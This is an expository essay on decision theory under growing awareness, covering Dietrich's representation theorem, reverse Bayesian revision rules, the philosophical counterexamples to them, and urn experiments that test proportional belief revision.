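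Each comparison needs only a finite refinement, but the comparisons together involve infinitely many events. Dietrich shows that the extended relation satisfies Savage's postulates. He then applies Kopylov's 2007 version of Savage's theorem, which doesn't require the agent to rank acts on every conceivable event, and restricts the resulting probabilities to the states she conceives. The extended relation may use more states than any context she reaches. Conversely, expected utility within each context implies Axioms 1, 3 and 5, while deriving Axioms 2, 4 and 6 also requires the three rules.

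### Why one utility scale may not be enough

Since one can choose the utility scale separately in each context, it is tempting to choose the scales so that every outcome keeps the same utility wherever it occurs. R1 lets one do this for any two contexts. With three it can be impossible, as an agent with these utilities illustrates:

| | a | b | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | – |
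| Context 2 | 0 | 1 | – | – | 5 | 6 |
| Context 3 | – | – | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Any two of these contexts share exactly two outcomes, which the agent ranks in the same order, so R1 holds. The utilities still can't be rescaled to match across all three contexts. Adding a constant doesn't change the gap between two utilities, so only multiplication matters. Contexts 1 and 2 need the same multiplier because b − a is 1 in both, and contexts 2 and 3 need the same multiplier because h − g is 1 in both. But f − e is 1 in context 1 and 2 in context 3, so the multiplier for context 1 would have to be twice that for context 3.

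The mismatch affects her preferences between gambles. In context 1, she is indifferent between a fair coin toss for b or e and one for a or f, since both are worth 1.5. In context 2, she is indifferent between a toss for b or g and one for a or h. These preferences suggest that moving from e to f is worth as much to her as moving from g to h. Yet in context 3 she prefers a toss for f or g, worth 4.5, to one for e or h, worth 4.

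This can happen only if she never conceives all six outcomes at once. In a context with all six, R1 would require preserving the comparisons from each of the three smaller contexts, but those comparisons contradict one another. Utility revision is therefore sometimes necessary, depending on which contexts the model contains.

One scale is enough if all the contexts share at least two outcomes. One of these outcomes can be given a utility of 0 and the other 1 in every context. Any two of the utility functions then agree on both outcomes and, by R1, on every other outcome they share. This works only if the agent prefers one of the two outcomes to the other, a requirement Dietrich omits when stating the condition. One scale is also enough if the contexts fall into groups, each with its own pair of shared outcomes, and contexts from different groups have no outcome in common.

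### Stable, unified and classical agents

Dietrich also defines three stricter kinds of rationalization:

| | Utilities | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Unified | each outcome has one fixed utility | each event has one fixed weight, which the agent rescales in each context |
| Stable | each outcome has one fixed utility | each event has one fixed probability wherever she conceives it in the same way |
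| Classical | a coarse outcome has the expected utility of the objective outcomes in it | each objective event has one fixed probability, however she conceives it |

The unified kind follows Ahn and Ergin's model. In the refinement example, weights of 3 for a, 2 for b, 5 for {c,d} and 3.75 each for c and d produce all the probabilities before and after. R2 does not guarantee that such weights exist. Suppose an agent finds a and b equally likely when she conceives only those two, and b and c equally likely when she conceives only those two, but assigns probability 0.6 to a and 0.4 to c when she conceives only a and c. No weights fit all three contexts, but R2 still holds because any two of the contexts share only one state. If all the contexts share a non-null event, R2 does guarantee that the weights exist.

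Requiring stable probabilities is too strict for an agent who discovers new states. If dry weather and rain had to stay at 0.6 and 0.4, hail could only have a probability of zero. Yet stability also permits odd changes. If the agent merges states c and d while also reconceiving a and b, she preserves no state, and the merged state can have any probability, whatever c and d had before. Similarly, a stable agent could give "rich" a higher utility than either "moderately rich" or "very rich".

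The classical kind excludes all this. If "moderately rich" has a utility of 6, "very rich" has a utility of 10, and the agent would have a 75% chance of being moderately rich given that she is rich, then "rich" must have a utility of 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 = 7. To get classical probabilities when the agent's states are exhaustive, Dietrich adds an axiom under which her preference between two acts doesn't depend on how she represents them. For example, whether she prefers a guaranteed $50 to a bet that pays $100 if some event occurs must not depend on how she divides up that event.

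Dietrich finds the classical agent implausible. Someone who weighs "moderately rich" and "very rich" to evaluate "rich" seems to have conceived of both already. In the working paper, he writes that an agent who doesn't conceive the objective states won't know that two acts from different contexts are equivalent, so she has no reason to treat them alike. The classical agent makes more sense if her unawareness is non-radical, because she could then think in coarse terms for simplicity and consider the details only when assigning numbers. Dietrich leaves open whether anyone's mind works this way.

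### Stable preferences and reversed choices

An agent who satisfies the axioms is consistent in her own terms, meaning that she ranks any two acts, outcomes or events the same way in every context where she conceives both. This guarantee is weak for acts, because she can conceive the same act in two contexts only if both contexts have exactly the same states.

An observer who describes an agent's options objectively may see the agent's choices reverse between contexts. In Dietrich's example, the agent considers the possibilities that one country attacks another and that the second attacks the first, and she finds each unlikely. In a different context, she considers a single state, "war", and finds it likely because she doesn't notice that a war would have to start with one of those attacks.

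Suppose she gives each of the two attacks a probability of 0.05 when she separates them, but gives "war" 0.3 when she doesn't. She can bet on war or on a fair die showing a six, for the same prize. The six has a probability of about 0.17 in both contexts, so she bets on the die in the first context and on war in the second. Her choice changes even though the objective options are the same. This doesn't violate any of the axioms, because the two attacks and the undivided "war" are different events for her. Bets on coins and dice alone can't reverse in this way, since their probabilities are stable.

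Experiments often find the opposite effect. Tversky and Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), found that people judge an event more probable when its description lists its parts, and less probable when the description of the alternative lists its own. In an earlier experiment that Ahn and Ergin cite, car mechanics judged why a car wouldn't start, and their estimates for a given part depended on whether the experimenters listed its components. The mechanics surely knew of these faults, so they had more likely overlooked them than been unable to conceive of them. Theorem 1 permits these effects but doesn't predict them, because it is compatible with changes in either direction. "War" became less probable when the agent split it, while the probability of {c,d} rose from 0.5 to 0.6.

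Idson, Krantz and colleagues report in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that people's probability estimates for two complementary possibilities can add up to more or less than one. Dietrich's agent can't have such probabilities within a single context, so fitting these judgments into his model would require assuming that asking about each possibility puts the agent in a different context.

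## What the theorem tells an agent who meets the unforeseen

R1 and R2 determine how an agent carries her old utilities and probabilities into a new context, but not how likely a new state is or how good a new outcome is. Her choice can depend on those two numbers. Suppose she is choosing between cycling to work and taking the bus. Cycling has a utility of 10 if it stays dry and 2 if it rains, and the bus has a utility of 6 whatever the weather. If she gives dry weather a probability of 0.6 and rain 0.4, cycling has an expected utility of 6.8, so she cycles.

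Then hail occurs to her, along with an outcome she had never considered, falling off and getting injured. If she gives hail a probability of h and the injury a utility of u on her old scale, cycling is now worth

(1 − h) × 6.8 + h × u,

while the bus is still worth 6. If u is 0, she should cycle only if h is below about 0.12. If u is −10, the threshold falls to about 0.05. R1 and R2 supply the 6.8, which spares her from evaluating dry weather and rain all over again, but she has to find h and u for herself.

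### Act independence

Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum propose a way to fill part of this gap in Karni and Vierø's model, where a state records the outcome of every available act. They assume act independence, which means that the outcome of one act is statistically independent of the outcomes of the others. They think this is plausible for groundwater contamination from fracking and an explosion at a terminal for imported gas. They think it is implausible for catching HIV from a shared needle and from unprotected sex, since both risks depend on how common the virus is.

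Suppose an agent thinks that fracking is always safe and that importing gas causes an accident with probability 0.1. She then discovers that fracking can cause an accident too, and learns that the probability of this is δ = 0.2:

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracking | safe | safe | accident | accident |
| Importing gas | safe | accident | safe | accident |
| Probability before | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
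| Probability after | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Reverse Bayesianism gives the first two numbers in the last row, because each old state keeps a share 1 − δ of its probability. It doesn't determine how s₃ and s₄ divide the remaining 0.2. Act independence does. If L(s) is the set of old states in which every other act has the same outcome as in the new state s, then

p̂(s) = δ · p(L(s)).

The old state matching s₃ is s₁, so s₃ has probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Importing gas still causes an accident with probability 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.1, as it should if the discovery was only about fracking.

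The agent still needs δ, which the model assumes she learns from the discovery. Act independence therefore leaves her with one unknown probability instead of several. When act independence fails, she also needs to know how the new risk correlates with the old ones. Dietrich's states are not built from acts, so an agent in his model would have to add independence as a separate assumption about her probabilities. Independence would not help her assign a utility to a new outcome in either model.

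### Expecting to discover something

Dietrich's agent doesn't anticipate her own discoveries. His model assigns no probability to a move from one context to another, so it can't represent a planner who keeps money in reserve because she expects to learn of dangers she can't yet name. Such caution is common and often sensible. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson point out in *Beyond Uncertainty* that people can often predict that their awareness will grow, though not what they will become aware of. One of their examples is solar radiation management, a proposed technique for reducing climate change. Even its proponents admit that nobody can yet predict its global consequences.

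Karni and Vierø modelled an agent with such expectations in 2017 by adding a residual outcome, "something other than what I can describe". *Reverse Bayesianism: Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the model with a drug company choosing between two research programmes. The company can describe two outcomes, a treatment for a certain condition and failure, which give four states, or nine with the residual outcome. If it realises that the research might instead yield a treatment for some other condition, it can fully describe nine states out of 16.

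The four original states keep their relative probabilities. The probability of a further surprise can fall or rise, since a discovery may leave fewer things to find or suggest that there are many more. Schipper notes that Vierø developed this approach further in 2021 and 2023, and that it covers the discovery of new outcomes, whereas his own model covers new states.

Dietrich's model allows vague concepts, so his agent could have a coarse outcome or state called "something else". But no axiom would link the utility or probability she assigns it to the utility or probability she assigns to whatever she later finds in it.

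### Two counterexamples to proportional revision

An agent who keeps the old ratios may be making a mistake if her discovery is relevant to them. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue on these grounds that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality.

In one of their examples, your partner has told you that she is working late, but you see her go into your best friend's house. You become convinced that they are having an affair, rather than being warm friends or mere acquaintances. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to a warm friendship, and this change looks reasonable.

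Whether the example conflicts with R2 depends on what "warm friends" covered at the start. Suppose it covered only ordinary visits between friends. The discovery then adds a state, and your probabilities might change like this:

| | Affair | Warm friends, ordinary visit | Acquaintances | Warm friends, planning a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.05 | not conceived |
| After | 0.4 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.5 |

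The three old states keep their ratios, so R2 holds. But a warm friendship of one kind or the other now has a probability of 0.575 and is more likely than an affair. Alternatively, "warm friends" may already have covered party planning without your noticing. In that case the discovery splits this state, and R2 requires you to keep only the ratio between an affair and mere acquaintance. Either way, you can revise your beliefs as the example suggests without violating R2.

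Steele and Stefánsson anticipate this kind of defence, which says that "warm friends" is a different proposition before and after the discovery. They call it ad hoc, because it is more natural to say that you are thinking about the same proposition throughout. This criticism is less damaging to Dietrich, because his definition of a preserved event was part of his model from the start and wasn't added to handle awkward examples. But if an observer can always redescribe what a concept used to cover, little will count as a violation of R2.

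The second example is a refinement. You wonder which film the local cinema is showing, and consider French and German thrillers and comedies. You then realise that the difficulty of the language also matters, since your French and German are poor. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, which you associate with thrillers. Your probability for a thriller therefore rises, say from 0.5 to 0.62.

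Karni and Vierø's rule for discoveries that split every state would forbid this, because under that rule each old state must keep its total probability. R2 doesn't forbid it, because all four old states have split into an easy and a difficult version, which leaves no preserved events for R2 to apply to.

R2 applies if we change the example slightly. Steele and Stefánsson mention that the distinction might apply only to French, for instance if German films didn't vary in difficulty. Then "German thriller" and "German comedy" are preserved, and R2 requires the ratio of their probabilities to stay the same. But suppose thinking about easy French also makes you realise that the owner would probably choose thrillers in any language. You used to think a German thriller and a German comedy equally likely, and now you think the thriller more likely, which does violate R2.

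The disputed premise is Axiom 2**, the part of Dietrich's sure-thing principle that concerns reconceived states. A bet on a German thriller and a bet on a German comedy both pay nothing if the film is French. By Axiom 2**, splitting the states in which the film is French can't change an agent's preference between the two bets. Savage ignored states in which two acts agree because they give no reason to prefer either act. This seems convincing as long as the agent's beliefs are fixed. Across contexts, though, the axiom also assumes that a new way of thinking about French films can't give her a reason to change her mind about German ones, which is much easier to doubt.

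### Is it awareness or evidence?

A defender of proportional revision can reply that these examples combine two steps. First you become aware of something and keep the old ratios, and then you learn something or draw an inference and change them. Steele and Stefánsson reject this reply because the second step would be an odd, spontaneous piece of learning. In the film example, you receive no new information from outside. You already believed that the owner was simple-minded, and you only needed the idea of language difficulty to connect this belief with the choice of film.

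The reply seems better suited to the surprise party, where a friend's suggestion may be some evidence that a party is likely. It also fits one feature of Dietrich's model. Two contexts with the same state space must have the same probabilities, which leaves no room for ordinary learning, so it is natural to read R2 as a rule for an agent whose evidence stays fixed. On this reading, the modified film example is still a problem unless we count the inference about the owner as evidence or say that a rational agent would have made it earlier.

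### The tenant and the coin

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, presents two cases that look formally alike but seem to call for different revisions. In the first, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord who also lives in the flat. You hear singing from the shower and assign probability 0.5 each to the singer being Bob and being the landlord. As far as you are aware, Bob is the only tenant, so "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" are equivalent. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. It seems right to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely and to raise the probability that a tenant is singing.

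In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You think the tails side always shows a lion, so you assign a probability of 0.5 each to heads and the lion. Then you discover that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. It seems right to keep heads and tails at 0.5 each and lower the probability of the lion.

| | First possibility | Second possibility | New possibility | What should stay equal |
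|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | landlord | Bob | other tenant | landlord and Bob |
| Coin | heads | lion | Stonehenge | heads and tails |

Mahtani uses the two cases against a weaker rule that Steele and Stefánsson proposed, which preserves the ratio of two probabilities only when the discovery is irrelevant to it. The discovery is irrelevant whenever both old possibilities are incompatible with the new one. Heads and the lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so they would have to stay equally likely, and the probability of heads on a fair coin would fall below 0.5. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction will give the right answer in both cases.

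In Dietrich's model, discovering the other tenant can be an expansion, which preserves "landlord" and "Bob" and keeps them equally probable under R2. But the coin case can be a refinement, if your original state was "tails, whatever is on it" and has now split in two. R2 then allows heads to stay at 0.5 but doesn't require it. R3 can require it if this coin toss is one of the events with stable probabilities.

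This gives the right answers, but only because the observer has classified the two discoveries differently. Your earlier probabilities were the same in both cases, so they provide no basis for the distinction. Mahtani explains the difference by proposing that you already had attitudes to possibilities you weren't consciously considering. If the singer turned out to be another tenant, you would be mildly curious on a first visit to what looks like shared accommodation, but astonished if you had often stayed in the flat. On this view, many supposed cases of unawareness are really unconscious belief, and some of the changes are ordinary conditioning on evidence. Mahtani leaves aside radically new concepts, for which such prior attitudes are less plausible.

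### Treating every discovery as a refinement

One could also drop the distinction between expansion and refinement. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that every growth in awareness is a refinement. Someone who wonders whether a wrapped book contains a novel or poems also has a catch-all possibility, "something else". If short stories then occur to her, she splits the catch-all into short stories and whatever remains.

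Critics object that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to a catch-all. De Canson replies that many other propositions are just as hard to assess, and that some catch-alls are easy. For example, "It won't rain" covers everything other than rain, and people assign probabilities to it every day. Steele and Stefánsson accept that an agent may have a catch-all in mind, but doubt that rationality requires her to. De Canson's hardest case is someone convinced that every book must be a novel or a collection of poems, who therefore has no catch-all to split. De Canson treats her conviction as a failure to recognise what is logically possible, which is a long-standing problem for Bayesian theory in general.

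The proposal is about how to represent discoveries rather than how to revise probabilities, but it affects what revision rules require. Suppose the agent gives a novel 0.5, poems 0.3 and something else 0.2. She then thinks of short stories and splits "something else" into short stories and a new catch-all. Under a rule that preserves the total probability of any possibility she splits, these two must share 0.2. R2 requires only that the ratio of novels to poems stay at five to three, so she could change to 0.4 for a novel, 0.24 for poems, 0.26 for short stories and 0.1 for something else. R2 would require the same ratio if short stories were an expansion. Adopting de Canson's view therefore changes little for Dietrich's agent, but it would sharply restrict an agent who follows the stricter rule.

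### Urn experiments

Becker and his colleagues tested whether people keep the old ratios in practice. In their first experiment, 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws, with replacement, from an urn containing 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190. They estimated the probability of each prize, and the payments were designed to reward honest answers. The experimenters then brought out a second urn, showed that it contained a new prize, and emptied its 15 balls into the first. The new prize was 15 tokens for some participants and 375 for others. Everyone then estimated the probabilities of all three prizes.

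The true probabilities of the two old prizes fell from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.32 and 0.48, which left their ratio unchanged. Some participants had been told that the first urn contained "two and only two prizes", while others had been warned that new balls might be added. In three of the four treatments, Becker and colleagues found no significant change in the average ratio of participants' estimates. In the fourth, where participants had been warned and then saw the high prize, the average change was significant but tiny. Estimates for the old prizes fell by about 8 to 14 percentage points, so participants were not just repeating their first answers.

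These results describe averages. According to the team's 2023 conference slides, only 68 of 343 participants kept exactly the same ratio. Most of the others changed it somewhat, and in three treatments the changes in the two directions roughly balanced. In the fourth, 61 people changed it in one direction and 29 in the other. So the experiment supports proportional revision as a description of the typical response, with a fair amount of individual error.

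In the second experiment, 174 students at Warwick Business School made 30 draws from each of four virtual urns containing marbles of unknown colours. After each draw they estimated the share of every colour they had seen and of "any other" colour. The ratios again showed no systematic change when a new colour appeared. About a third of the participants still expected an unseen colour after the last draw. In the first experiment, by contrast, nearly everyone's estimates for the two known prizes totalled 100% before the surprise, even among those who had been warned.

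The second experiment also bears on the choice between R2 and stricter rules. When a new colour appeared, participants gave that colour and the remaining unseen ones a higher total than they had given to all unseen colours before. R2 allows this increase, which may be the effect Tversky and Koehler found when they listed an event's parts. But the participants had also just drawn a marble of the new colour, which is a good reason to think such marbles more common.

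Both experiments test R2, mainly for expansion. They don't test R3, which is about stable probabilities across many contexts, or R1, because participants reported no utilities for outcomes they had come to see differently. They also made proportional revision easy to justify, because the old balls visibly stayed in the urn and the new ones carried no information about them. Becker (2023) acknowledges in *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes* that a careful reverse Bayesian and someone who just leaves the ratios alone would give the same answers.

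The team therefore ran a follow-up with 241 participants, in which the contents of an urn could change partway through 40 draws. The participants knew when this became possible, and half also knew that the new urn would have five equally common colours. In the published paper, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues report that when such a change is possible, people eventually abandon their old model for a completely different one. Steele and Stefánsson would expect this, since a surprise here can also be evidence about the old possibilities.

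A direct test of refinement would have to split a colour people already knew about. Experimenters could ask for the probabilities of green, yellow and blue, and then reveal that blue balls may be light or dark. R2 would require the ratio of green to yellow to stay the same, while the stricter rule would also require blue's total probability to stay the same. The test needs a third colour because, with only green and blue at the start, R2 would put almost no constraint on the probabilities.

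### Weaker rules

An agent who discovers that she overlooked something may reasonably doubt that she can assign it a single probability. Chakravarty and colleagues describe Dominiak and Tserenjigmid's generalisation of reverse Bayesianism, in which the agent may perceive ambiguity after a discovery. She then has a set of probability measures and judges each act by its lowest expected utility across the set. The cyclist, for example, might allow any probability of hail from 0.05 to 0.25. If an injury has a utility of 0, the expected utility of cycling ranges from 5.1 to 6.46, so she values it at 5.1 and takes the bus. Dietrich's theorem doesn't cover such agents, because in general they violate the sure-thing principle even within a single context.

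The agent may also be unsure what her initial probabilities should have been. Suppose she considers two weather models and acts on whichever she trusts more. The first gives dry weather 0.6 and rain 0.4, and the second gives them 0.3 and 0.7. She initially trusts the first model more. When hail occurs to her, she revises each model proportionally, but thinking about hail also leads her to trust the second model more than the first. The ratio of dry weather to rain in the probabilities she acts on changes from 3:2 to 3:7. Judged by her choices, she has violated R2, although she revised both models as it requires.
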